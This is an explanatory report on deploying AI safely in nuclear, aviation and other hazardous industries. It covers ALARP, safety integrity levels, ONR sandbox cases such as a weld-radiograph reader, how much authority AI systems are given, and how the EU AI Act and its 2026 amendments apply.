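# Deploying AI Safely and Ethically in Safety-Critical Industries

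## What safety-critical industries require before they trust a system

In safety-critical industries, a failure of equipment, software or human judgement can kill people, destroy property on a large scale or contaminate the surroundings. The usual examples are nuclear power, aviation, railways, chemical manufacture and offshore oil and gas. Before a company in one of these industries puts a control or protection system into service, it must show why people should rely on it, and seeming to work is not enough. Regulators and engineers have spent decades settling what a company must do to show this.

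Many of these companies now want to use artificial intelligence for tasks such as predicting when a pump will need maintenance or searching inspection images for defects. In a nuclear plant, inspectors use radiography to check many of the welds that join pipes and vessels. They pass X-rays through the metal and examine the image for cracks, pores and places where the weld has not fused. An AI model can read the same images, but if it misses a crack, the crack may stay in a pipe that carries hot, pressurised, radioactive water.

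### Basic vocabulary

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes this definition from earlier work on safety engineering. The signalling that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track is safety-critical, but the railway's payroll software is not, however expensive its failures. Whether a system is safety-critical also depends on how it is used. A weld-reading model is safety-critical when its output determines whether a pipe enters service, but not when an archivist uses it to sort old films.

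A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a tank full of chlorine. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so two identical tanks present the same hazard but different risks if one is beside a school and the other is in a desert. A safety function is an action that brings a plant or machine to a safe state or keeps it there, such as shutting a chemical reactor's feed valve when the pressure gets too high.

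The dutyholder is the organisation legally responsible for controlling the risks of an installation or activity. On a British nuclear site, it is the company that holds the site licence. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), maintains that the licensee cannot delegate its prime responsibility for safety, and repeats this rule in the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). If a contractor takes radiographs of a pipe and a software firm supplies the model that analyses them, the licensee is still responsible for the pipe's safety.

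### Goal-setting regulation and the ALARP test

British law mostly sets goals for operators and lets them decide how to meet them. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers more often speak of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from the general workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal documents. A nuclear licensee must also produce an adequate safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

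The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether a coal mine's owner should have made a roof safe. The court weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An owner may leave out a precaution only by showing that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a precaution is still required when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk. According to HSE, the courts have added little guidance since.

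No statute gives a number for "gross". ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors published in October 2025, records the factors that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. They were up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public, and around ten for higher risks to the public.

A made-up example shows how the factor works. Ten workers each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, and a new guard would halve that risk for the machine's remaining twenty years. The guard would prevent 0.00005 × 10 × 20 = 0.01 deaths. If the operator values a prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £20,000. With a factor of three, the operator would have to spend up to £60,000 before it could call the cost grossly disproportionate.

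ONR accepts calculations like this as support for an argument, but never as the whole argument. Its inspectors start by asking what more the operator could do and why it should not do it. Whether the operator can afford the measure is irrelevant. In familiar situations, ONR will usually accept "relevant good practice", meaning the controls that normally reduce that kind of risk to ALARP. For novel technology, such as AI in a nuclear plant, established practice is only a starting point, and the operator has to argue the rest in detail.

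Alongside ALARP, British regulators use bands of tolerability. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for either group, and anything in between is tolerable. Under ONR's 2026 draft, a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000 of a radiation accident that kills 100 or more people is also unacceptable. The ALARP duty applies in every band, so an operator whose risk is already 1 in 2 million must still take a further precaution if it is cheap. An operator that has done everything reasonably practicable may still be running an unacceptable risk, and ONR may then consider shutting down the plant.

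Parts of this system are changing. A government taskforce argued in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that regulation had become overly conservative and that ministers, rather than individual regulators, should set the national standard for tolerable risk. The government has since promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. But in late September, Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days overdue. The government aims to finish the whole programme by the end of 2027, subject to Parliament's timetable (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). ONR's revised principles should appear sooner, in December 2026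 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future*, 2026). A dutyholder that starts an AI project now should expect the wording of the test to change before the project ends.

### Graded failure rates and prescribed development

Engineers also need to decide how reliable each safety function has to be. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment, they assign each function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has a reliability target, which is defined differently for functions needed no more than once a year and functions in frequent or continuous use.

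| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when called on | Frequent or continuous use: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

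If the pressure in a chemical reactor runs away once in ten years, and the operator will accept a rupture at most once in 5,000 years, then the function that shuts the feed valve may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. That puts it at safety integrity level (SIL) 2. Higher levels also require stricter methods of design, review and testing. These methods matter most for software, because its faults are human mistakes, which engineers can't measure in advance as they can measure wear in a valve.

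Aviation regulators rely heavily on prescribed methods of this sort. They first grade failures by consequence. Under the European and American rules for large airliners, a "major" failure, which significantly adds to the crew's workload or reduces safety margins, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" failure, which could kill or seriously injure a few of those on board, should occur no more than about once in 10 million. A "catastrophic" failure, which could destroy the aircraft, should occur no more than once in a billion, and no single fault may be able to cause it.

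The one-in-a-billion limit is based on past records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. The aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, so regulators set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all systems together. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit among them, which gives one in a billion per flight hour for each.

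Developers follow DO-178C, the industry's software standard, rather than trying to prove such a rate for software. The standard grades software by the worst result of its failure. Level A software, where a fault could be catastrophic, has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at Level D. At Level A, developers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code, and must explain any code that isn't linked to a requirement. Feakins and colleagues make the general point that confidence in an aircraft rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many.

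The two traditions overlap in practice, since British nuclear inspectors also look for compliance with technical standards and aviation rules also contain goals. They differ in who must work out what evidence would show that a system is safe. A developer who follows a prescribed process knows in advance what the regulator will accept, but the process may lag behind the technology. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives this lag as one reason for setting goals instead, because operators and developers know best how to control the risks of a fast-changing industry. Under goals, however, they must work out for themselves how to convince a sceptic.

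### How the safety case spread

Safety-critical industries in Britain use safety cases for this purpose, and they adopted them largely in response to accidents. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and released radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. The nuclear industry responded by adopting safety cases in 1965. A fire at King's Cross underground station killed 31 people in 1987. The next year, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167, and a train collision near Clapham Junction killed 35. The railways and the offshore industry then adopted safety cases too. The most recent addition is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017.

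In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan with all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the official review found that the people responsible for it had let it become a paperwork exercise. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" when the people writing a safety case assume that the system is safe and collect documents to support that assumption. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* made a similar complaint about nuclear practice and said safety cases should serve the dutyholders who run the plant rather than exist to win approval.

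There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopted the method because it looked sensible and that robust studies of its effect are lacking. The argument for safety cases is that people who have to explain in writing why a system is safe, to a reader who may disagree, are more likely to notice what they do not know. This is plausible, but it works only if they write the explanation while they can still change the design.

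### Why machine learning fits badly

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas in machine learning an algorithm derives the rules from examples. To build the weld reader, developers would gather thousands of radiographs on which qualified inspectors have marked the defects. The model is typically a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first answers are useless. During training, a computer runs images through the formula, measures how far each answer is from the inspector's label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. This is called supervised learning because every example comes with its expected answer. Developers keep some images out of training to test the result.

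Developers can freeze a model's weights after training. The resulting static model uses the same weights for every weld it inspects. Other models keep learning from the images they process in service. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, mostly leaves out models that keep learning. Their owner would have to show that every possible future change in behaviour is safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases.

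The usual method of checking software fails even for a static model. If the requirement is "report every crack longer than 3 millimetres", a reviewer of a conventional program can find the lines that measure a crack and compare its length with 3, read them, and test them with cracks just above and below the limit. In a neural network, the reviewer finds lines that multiply and add, which are equally correct whether the model finds every crack or none. How well the model finds cracks depends on its weights, which are set by training rather than written by a programmer.

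The problems start with the specification, before anyone writes code. Adelard observes that if engineers could state the right answer for every possible image, they could probably do the job without AI. Instead, they give a broad instruction, such as "find the defects", and the training images become the real specification. If those images include few cracks in thick-walled pipe, the specification has a gap that nobody will find by reading the requirements.

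Models are also harder to repair than conventional software. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines, but retraining a model to catch one kind of missed crack changes weights that also affect its answers on every other image, so the developer must repeat all the tests. Test results are also hard to extend from one case to another. An engineer who has loaded a beam with 10 and 20 tonnes can say a good deal about how it will behave at 15, but a model may give opposite answers on two radiographs that a person can hardly tell apart.

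British nuclear assessors ordinarily want two kinds of support for a computer-based system: proof that its makers worked to a high standard at every stage, and an independent examination of the finished product. Adelard finds that both are weaker for AI. Good practice in AI development is still unsettled and goes out of date quickly, and independent examiners can often do little with a trained model except test it from outside, which is very unlikely to give enough confidence alone. Adelard therefore recommends analysing the whole system around the model before the model itself. Its doubts matter most for claims that a model by itself has the reliability the upper SILs require. Aviation needs new software objectives, because a trained network cannot satisfy objectives that assume code can be traced to requirements, whereas a goal-setting regulator can already consider other evidence if the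 dutyholder can produce it.

### Safe, effective and ethical

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) compared British regulators of medicines, food, transport and energy. It found that they want products to do no harm, work as intended and deserve public trust, with someone to hold to account when things go wrong. An AI system in a hazardous plant faces the same demands, which can be expressed as three tests.

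A system is safe if the risk from using it is tolerable and the dutyholder has reduced that risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Some risk always remains. For the weld reader, the relevant risk comes from a plant that uses the model in its inspections. That risk depends on how often the model errs, who else looks at the image, and what later checks might find.

A weld-inspection system is effective if it does its job better than a qualified inspector, who also misses things. It must do so on the site's own images, including scratched and badly exposed ones, rather than on the cleaner set the developer used for testing. A model that flagged every weld as defective would never miss a crack, but it would be useless. Repair crews acting on its results would cut out sound welds and might receive a radiation dose unnecessarily.

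Deploying an AI system is ethical if the organisation treats the people affected justly and someone answers for the result. Suppose a model that checks weld images for cracks allows a plant to halve its inspection staff, and each remaining inspector must approve hundreds of the model's verdicts in a shift. The plant might find more cracks than before, but when one is missed, the blame will fall on an inspector who had only a few seconds to look at the image. Adelard's term for a person put in this position is "liability sink".

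## Deciding whether to use AI and how much authority to give it

A dutyholder can prevent some of these problems before it has a model. It first states the problem it wants to solve, then compares AI with a conventional solution, then works out what would happen if the AI were wrong. It decides the AI's authority, meaning how much the system may do without a person's agreement, only after these steps. A company that starts by choosing a product will probably give the AI whatever authority the vendor designed it to have.

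### Stating the problem and comparing solutions

A good problem statement describes a danger or a loss without mentioning AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries give a hypothetical example in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. In the example, a company's generators fail too often and cost too much to maintain, so the company wants 30 days' warning of a failure. It will count the project a success if downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and it requires that false alarms stay rare. Writing these targets down makes it harder for the company to redefine success later to suit the system it has bought.

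The next step is to check whether an established technology meets the need, which CISA advises operators to do before they consider AI. For the generator, a vibration sensor with a fixed alarm limit might be enough, and an engineer could explain every alarm it raised. An AI system might give earlier warning, but it would also need extra hardware and software, staff who can maintain it, and protection against new kinds of cyberattack.

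Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has tried out this comparison on two proposed uses of AI, reading weld radiographs and characterising nuclear waste. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) records seven months of work in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies discuss a proposed use in detail before anyone asks for permission. ONR wants dutyholders to compare AI with the alternatives over the whole life of the system, but concedes that they often have little real-world data for the comparison.

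In one of the waste proposals, AI would be less accurate than the method it would replace. Operators at nuclear sites pick out certain items by eye and check them with gamma detectors to keep intermediate-level waste separate from low-level waste. According to ONR, this manual process currently puts nothing in the wrong category. The AI that would replace the visual step has a detection performance of about 80%. The case for AI therefore depends on faster sorting, on keeping workers away from radiation, and on savings that the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates at more than £400 million if sites use the technology widely.

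The comparison can also favour AI. The ALARP test applies to precautions that use machine learning as much as to any others. If a model would spare workers a significant radiation dose at modest cost, the dutyholder may have to explain why it is not using one.

### Working out what happens when the AI is wrong

The harm from an AI error depends on what people stopped doing when they adopted the AI. CISA's generator example lists only the risk that staff replace equipment too early, and omits the risk that the model doesn't predict a failure. That error leaves the generator no worse off than before if the maintenance crew has kept its old inspection schedule, but if the crew has cut inspections because it trusts the model, the error can lead to a breakdown that the old schedule would have prevented.

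A safeguard may also catch some kinds of error but not others. In the waste-sorting proposal, a conventional gamma detector checks the items that the AI has identified, so it should reveal any that the AI picked out by mistake. But an item that the AI overlooked may never reach the detector unless the designers add a check on the remaining waste.

A second waste proposal gives the AI a smaller role. Operators need to know how runny a radioactive sludge is before they decide how far to fill a storage skip. A camera would film drops of sludge, and a model would trace how each drop changes shape to estimate the sludge's strength. Qualified staff would then decide how far to fill the skip. The provisional target in ONR's report is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. If the model were right about each drop 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would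 meet that target in about 97% of sets. But its errors are likely to be correlated, because the three drops come from the same sludge and are filmed under the same lighting, so the true figure could be closer to 90%.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) bases the amount of evidence it expects on the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may need no formal approval. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the developer has to show that the tool is fit for the job, with more evidence for higher risks. The dutyholder can therefore choose to pay for evidence about the model or for people and equipment to check its output.

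### Three ways to use AI around a safety function

The consequences of an error also depend on how the AI relates to the plant's safety functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), distinguishes three uses.

AI is hardest to justify when it is part of the safety function itself. For example, a model might monitor a camera feed for gas leaks and shut a valve when it detects one. If it misses a leak, the valve stays open. ISO/IEC notes that established functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. How hard the use is to justify also depends on the task, because engineers can check a model more easily when they understand the underlying science. They have a formula relating the flow in a pipe to the pressure drop along it, but none for what a crack looks like on film.

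In another arrangement, AI controls the equipment and conventional safety functions protect it. A model might adjust the feed to a chemical reactor to improve the yield, while an ordinary pressure switch shuts the feed valve if the pressure gets too high. The model can make mistakes without causing a rupture, as long as it cannot alter the switch or interfere with how the switch senses pressure.

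Even with this arrangement, the model's reliability affects the safety calculation. In the earlier reactor example, the pressure ran away once in ten years and the shut-off function had to meet SIL 2. Suppose the pressure runs away once a year under the AI controller. To keep ruptures to one in 5,000 years, the shut-off function may fail only once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. An operator who installs a less reliable controller may therefore have to buy a better safety function.

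The remaining use is in design, where engineers might ask an AI tool to write the code for a shutdown system or devise tests for it. The tool does not operate the plant, and the engineers have time to check its work. But if they miss a mistake, it can stay hidden until the plant needs the shutdown system. The weld reader does not fit any of the three uses exactly, but it is closest to this one because it operates no equipment and an error can leave a crack in a pipe for years.

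### Levels of authority

For aviation, EASA grades AI systems by how they share work with people. The same scale is useful in other industries.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information with no link to a decision | A model indexes archived weld films by pipe size |
| 1 | Assists a person who decides | A model estimates how runny a sludge is, and an operator decides how far to fill the skip |
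| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | A robot sorts waste while an operator watches and can stop it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A drone inspects a cooling tower and chooses its own route |

An AI can have more authority in practice than its formal level suggests. If an operator is too busy to question the sludge estimates and accepts every one, the model in effect decides how full the skips are.

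How much harm an AI system can do depends on more than its level of autonomy. A Level 3 drone over an empty field may be able to do less harm than a Level 1 system that advises reactor operators. The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators therefore use a chart with two dimensions, the AI's autonomy and the safety significance of its failure. A dutyholder needs to assess its system on both.

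The AI systems with the most authority have the least guidance. EASA's March 2024 guidance covered Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA published a consultation draft that also covers Level 3 and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

### Where AI belongs in a plant's networks

Engineers commonly describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in numbered layers from the machinery up to the company's offices. CISA maps typical and potential uses of AI onto these layers. The layer numbers show where a system sits in the network and are unrelated to EASA's levels of authority.

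| Purdue level | Equipment | Typical or potential use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control-room displays and supervisory systems for one process | Predictive models warn operators of early equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Predictive models forecast maintenance needs and recommend actions |
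| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and agents help with office work and analysis |

Predictive models, which turn measurements into a forecast or a category, typically work at Levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in response to written requests, typically belong at Levels 4 and 5, where they may use data that staff have exported from the plant. For example, an engineer could use one to search ten years of maintenance notes for earlier faults in a pump.

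CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). One reason is that these models can produce plausible but false statements. Developers also usually build some randomness into them, so an operator who asks the same question twice may get two different answers.

The agencies published this advice in December 2025, and language models have improved considerably since. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a dutyholder still has to show how often a model fails in its own plant and under what conditions. That is easier for a model with one narrow task. ONR points out that a person can check a defect a model has marked on a radiograph more easily than the output of a general-purpose generative model. *人工智能赋能核科技发展*, a review by researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy of the institute's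 own work with AI, similarly found that large models are still hard to explain and need extensive, strict verification before use in critical nuclear settings.

Agents raise a further problem because they can start actions as well as recommend them. CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, since a fault can grow before anyone notices it. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI a standing connection back in, so that an agent working on the exported data cannot operate equipment such as valves.

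An AI system kept off the control network can still do harm through the people who read its output. For example, a language model on the office network might draft a maintenance instruction with the wrong bolt tension, and separating the networks would not stop a fitter from following it. For safety-related work, someone competent has to check the instruction against the original engineering data.

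Some dutyholders may acquire AI without going through any of these steps, because vendors now build it into control equipment. Some of this equipment needs an internet connection to work. CISA recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features and that let the operator turn them off.

### The weld reader

Rolls-Royce Submarines and NNB Generation Company, which is building the Hinkley Point C power station, brought the weld case to ONR's sandbox. Under their proposal, two static models would do the first reading of the radiographs, which a radiographer does now. One model would separate cleared radiographs from those with defects, and the other would grade the defects as acceptable or actionable. A radiographer would then review a sample of the results.

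The target, which ONR describes as the current industry standard, is for tests to show, with 95% confidence, that the system finds at least 90% of actionable defects. ONR's report puts the benefit at roughly £20 million for a typical new-build project but gives no breakdown. Much of it presumably comes from reading films faster and with fewer radiographers.

If the 90% applies to the two models together, each has to do better than 90%, because a defect gets through if the first model clears the film or the second grades the defect as acceptable. If each model handled 95% of actionable defects correctly and their errors were independent, together they would find 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

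ONR describes the radiographer's role in two ways that give the AI different amounts of authority. In the first, the radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect and periodically checks the cleared ones, so a person would see each alleged defect before a crew cuts out the weld. In the second, the radiographer only samples the AI's decisions, so a false positive could lead directly to an unnecessary repair. The companies would have to decide which role the radiographer has before they could assess the risk.

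Under either description, sampling is unlikely to catch an individual weld that the models have wrongly passed. Suppose a project produces 10,000 radiographs, of which 100 show an actionable defect, and the models find 90. If the radiographer checks a random 5% of the films that the models passed, the sample has about a 40% chance of including any of the ten missed defects. Sampling can help the company notice over time that the models are getting worse, but most of the missed defects will stay in the plant unless a later check, such as a pressure test, finds them.

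On EASA's scale, the system as a whole is probably at Level 2, because the models decide and a person oversees them. It is closer to Level 3 for a cleared film outside the sample, since nobody looks at that film. The companies could choose Level 1 instead by having a radiographer read every film and using the models for a second opinion. That would give up much of the saving, but the models could catch defects the radiographer missed. At the other extreme, the sandbox report raises the possibility of robots machining and welding the metal while the AI inspects it.

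The companies also need to find out how often the system would raise a false alarm on a sound weld, since most welds in a nuclear plant are sound. The existing tests cannot show this because the developers trained and tested the models only on images of defects.

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposal would conflict with existing regulation. It based that finding on limited information, does not treat it as a formal position, and expects the answer to depend on the detailed design.

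### Gradual and ambitious adoption

ONR wants the nuclear industry to start with AI that has little autonomy and little effect on safety, and to move gradually towards uses with more of both. Few nuclear plants use AI in operation yet, especially in safety-related work, so nobody has a long record to learn from. A dutyholder that starts with strict controls can measure the system's errors in service and later relax any control that proves unnecessary. If the system performs badly, the dutyholder finds out while people are still checking the results.

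Caution prolongs existing risks, because workers go on receiving radiation doses and old waste stays in ageing buildings while the industry gathers experience. ONR warns that lessons from one application may not carry over fully to another that relies more heavily on the AI. Even if a model has usually given good advice, its record does not show how the plant would cope with a wrong answer that nobody corrected.

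China's Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES) is a more ambitious programme to build reactors that breed fuel, generate power and convert long-lived waste into less troublesome material. *给核燃料发掘“新矿藏”，让核废料重新发电* (叶 and 刁, 2026) describes how its test plant, CiADS, will work. An accelerator drives protons at about 80% of the speed of light into a target, which releases neutrons into a reactor core. The core is subcritical, meaning it cannot sustain a chain reaction without those neutrons, so the chain reaction stops when the beam stops. Air cooling that needs no power then removes the remaining heat.

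In July 2026 the programme's leaders published a plan to build AI into every stage of such a plant, from design and commissioning to operation and maintenance. The Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) lists five layers: shared data, models of the plant's physics, control of physical equipment, coordination of AI agents, and continuous evolution. 孙 and 郑 (2026), in *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发*, write that the last layer includes continuous learning. The plan would therefore have agents and learning systems help run a reactor, whereas CISA and its partners would mostly keep agents on the business network.

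There are good arguments for the plan. The accelerator, target and core strongly affect one another, and AI may help with the new control problem of keeping all three stable for long periods. Engineers who plan for AI from the start can also install the sensors and data systems it needs, which is harder in a finished plant. The programme's technical director, He Yuan, argues that combining data with physical models and expert knowledge will reconcile opaque AI with strict nuclear safety requirements. A simple device that cuts the beam could also end the chain reaction, whatever the AI had done.

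That protection works only if the AI cannot override the device, and it does not cover some hazards, such as damage to the fuel or the cooling system. Continuous learning is a bigger obstacle, because Adelard doubts that anyone can show a system that keeps learning to be safe. The launch announcement described an architecture but gave no test results to answer those doubts. Zhan Wenlong, who leads ADANES, told 叶 and 刁 that there are no mature foreign standards to adopt and that the team is still working out safety regulation. Even this programme will advance in stages, with the test plant due to reach full power in 2030 and wide use hoped for around the middle of the century.

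A dutyholder can adopt part of the ambitious approach without taking on all of its risk. ONR suggests designing systems and facilities so they can be changed later. A new waste plant could include the cameras, data links and space that an autonomous sorting robot would need, while its first AI system only advises the operators.

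## Identifying the applicable rules and the accountable organisation

A dutyholder can work out which rules apply once it has decided what an AI system will do and how much authority the system will have. They depend on where the dutyholder will use the system, what equipment or activity the system affects, whether an error could hurt someone, and whether the dutyholder develops the system or only uses it. A model that stops a factory press comes under machinery law and one that redirects power comes under electricity law, even if both are the same kind of neural network.

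The company also has to distinguish law from advice. Statutes and regulations are binding. Regulators' guidance usually describes one way to comply, and a company may choose another if it can justify the choice. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, although a developer who ignores one that regulators accept, such as DO-178C in aviation, takes on a lot of extra work. Drafts are not binding. Most documents about AI in hazardous industries are still guidance or drafts, so the binding rules that apply to an AI system today are mostly older ones that do not mention AI.

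### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The main exception is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers AI across the whole economy. It also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems in the EU or people there use the output. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. An industrial system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or the job it does.

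To meet the product test, an AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The laws cover lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, among other things. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI. The most relevant here is use as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A plant that uses AI to monitor its workers' performance may also come under the employment category.

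Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is suitably accurate and secure. A deployer, which uses the system in its own work, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it in their workplace.

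None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the supporting technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, delays that the law firm Cooley calculates as 16 and 12 months. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with every change marked, which makes it easier to use than the amending regulation.

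A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can also keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A privately owned grid operator could therefore buy a controller in 2029 that has never met the Act's requirements. An operator that wants the documentation the Act would have required has to ask for it in the contract.

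### The meaning of "safety component"

Whether an AI system is high-risk often depends on whether it counts as a safety component. Under the Act, this term has always covered components that fulfil a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The 2026 amendment adds that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It also excludes systems that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, convenience or quality control.

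Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the result as a narrower test, but much of the old scope remains because another new paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Suppose a vendor sells a model that helps a robot arm pack boxes faster. Although the vendor advertises it as a productivity tool, the model is a safety component if an error could swing the arm into a walkway, but not if the worst an error could do is crush a box.

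A buyer should therefore not rely on the provider's description to identify the legal category. The provider determines the intended purpose and has a commercial reason to word it so that the system avoids the high-risk category. The dutyholder knows more about the robot's surroundings, so its own study of how errors could cause harm is a better guide.

The test is harder to apply to infrastructure. One of the Act's original recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but that it does not need in order to function. A water-pressure monitor fits this description, but a controller that balances the whole grid does not, because the grid cannot run without it. Yet the controller's failure could cut power to a hospital. The articles of an EU law take precedence over its recitals, and the new paragraph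 on dangerous failures suggests that the controller should be included, so a grid operator would be prudent to plan on that basis.

### Machinery and the risk of a gap

The Omnibus treats machinery differently from lifts and pressure equipment. Under the original AI Act, the maker of an AI-based machine guard would have had to meet both that Act and the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers in an existing law. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028, and the Commission has not yet completed them.

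Supporters of the move argue that two laws would make manufacturers do the same work twice. A company that makes press guards already assesses risks, compiles a technical file and, for some products, pays an outside body to check it. A second set of requirements, with its own standards, would add cost without necessarily making the guard safer. A single law would also let machinery specialists decide what the AI requirements mean for a press.

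It is less clear how much duplication there would have been. The European Union wrote in the Omnibus only that the two laws "might lead to overlaps", and the AI Act already let companies include its risk and quality work in their existing systems. For products that remain under the Act, the EU chose a milder remedy. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties can be limited because a product law already gives equal protection. Orrick gives the deadline as 2028, but the regulation's text has 2027. The EU could have used the same remedy for machinery.

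Critics of the move can point out that if the Commission is late, the AI Act's requirements would not fill the gap, because they no longer cover machinery. The Commission also has less time than the deadline suggests, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to send them the rules by about the start of April 2028, and manufacturers would then have four months to redesign their products.

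AI-based guards would still be regulated despite the gap. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and requires such systems to stay within defined limits. It is unclear whether a model counts as self-evolving if its behaviour stops changing after training. Until machinery has its own standards, manufacturers may also show compliance through standards written for the AI Act, but delays to the AI Act standards were one of the reasons for the Omnibus.

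The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. But the Omnibus does not require the Commission to carry over the deployer's duties, or the rule that suppliers of AI components must agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs. Factory owners still have duties under workplace safety law, which requires suitable equipment and trained operators. However, a guard manufacturer that buys its vision model from another company may have only its contract to rely on when it asks how the model was tested. The move reduces the burden on manufacturers, but their customers will have more to negotiate.

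### Aviation rules in preparation

Aviation has always been in the part of Annex I that now also covers machinery. The AI Act applies to aircraft mainly by obliging EU rule-makers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation law. The Omnibus extended this obligation to seven more articles of the EU's basic aviation regulation. "Taken into account" is weaker than the wording for machinery, where the new rules must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

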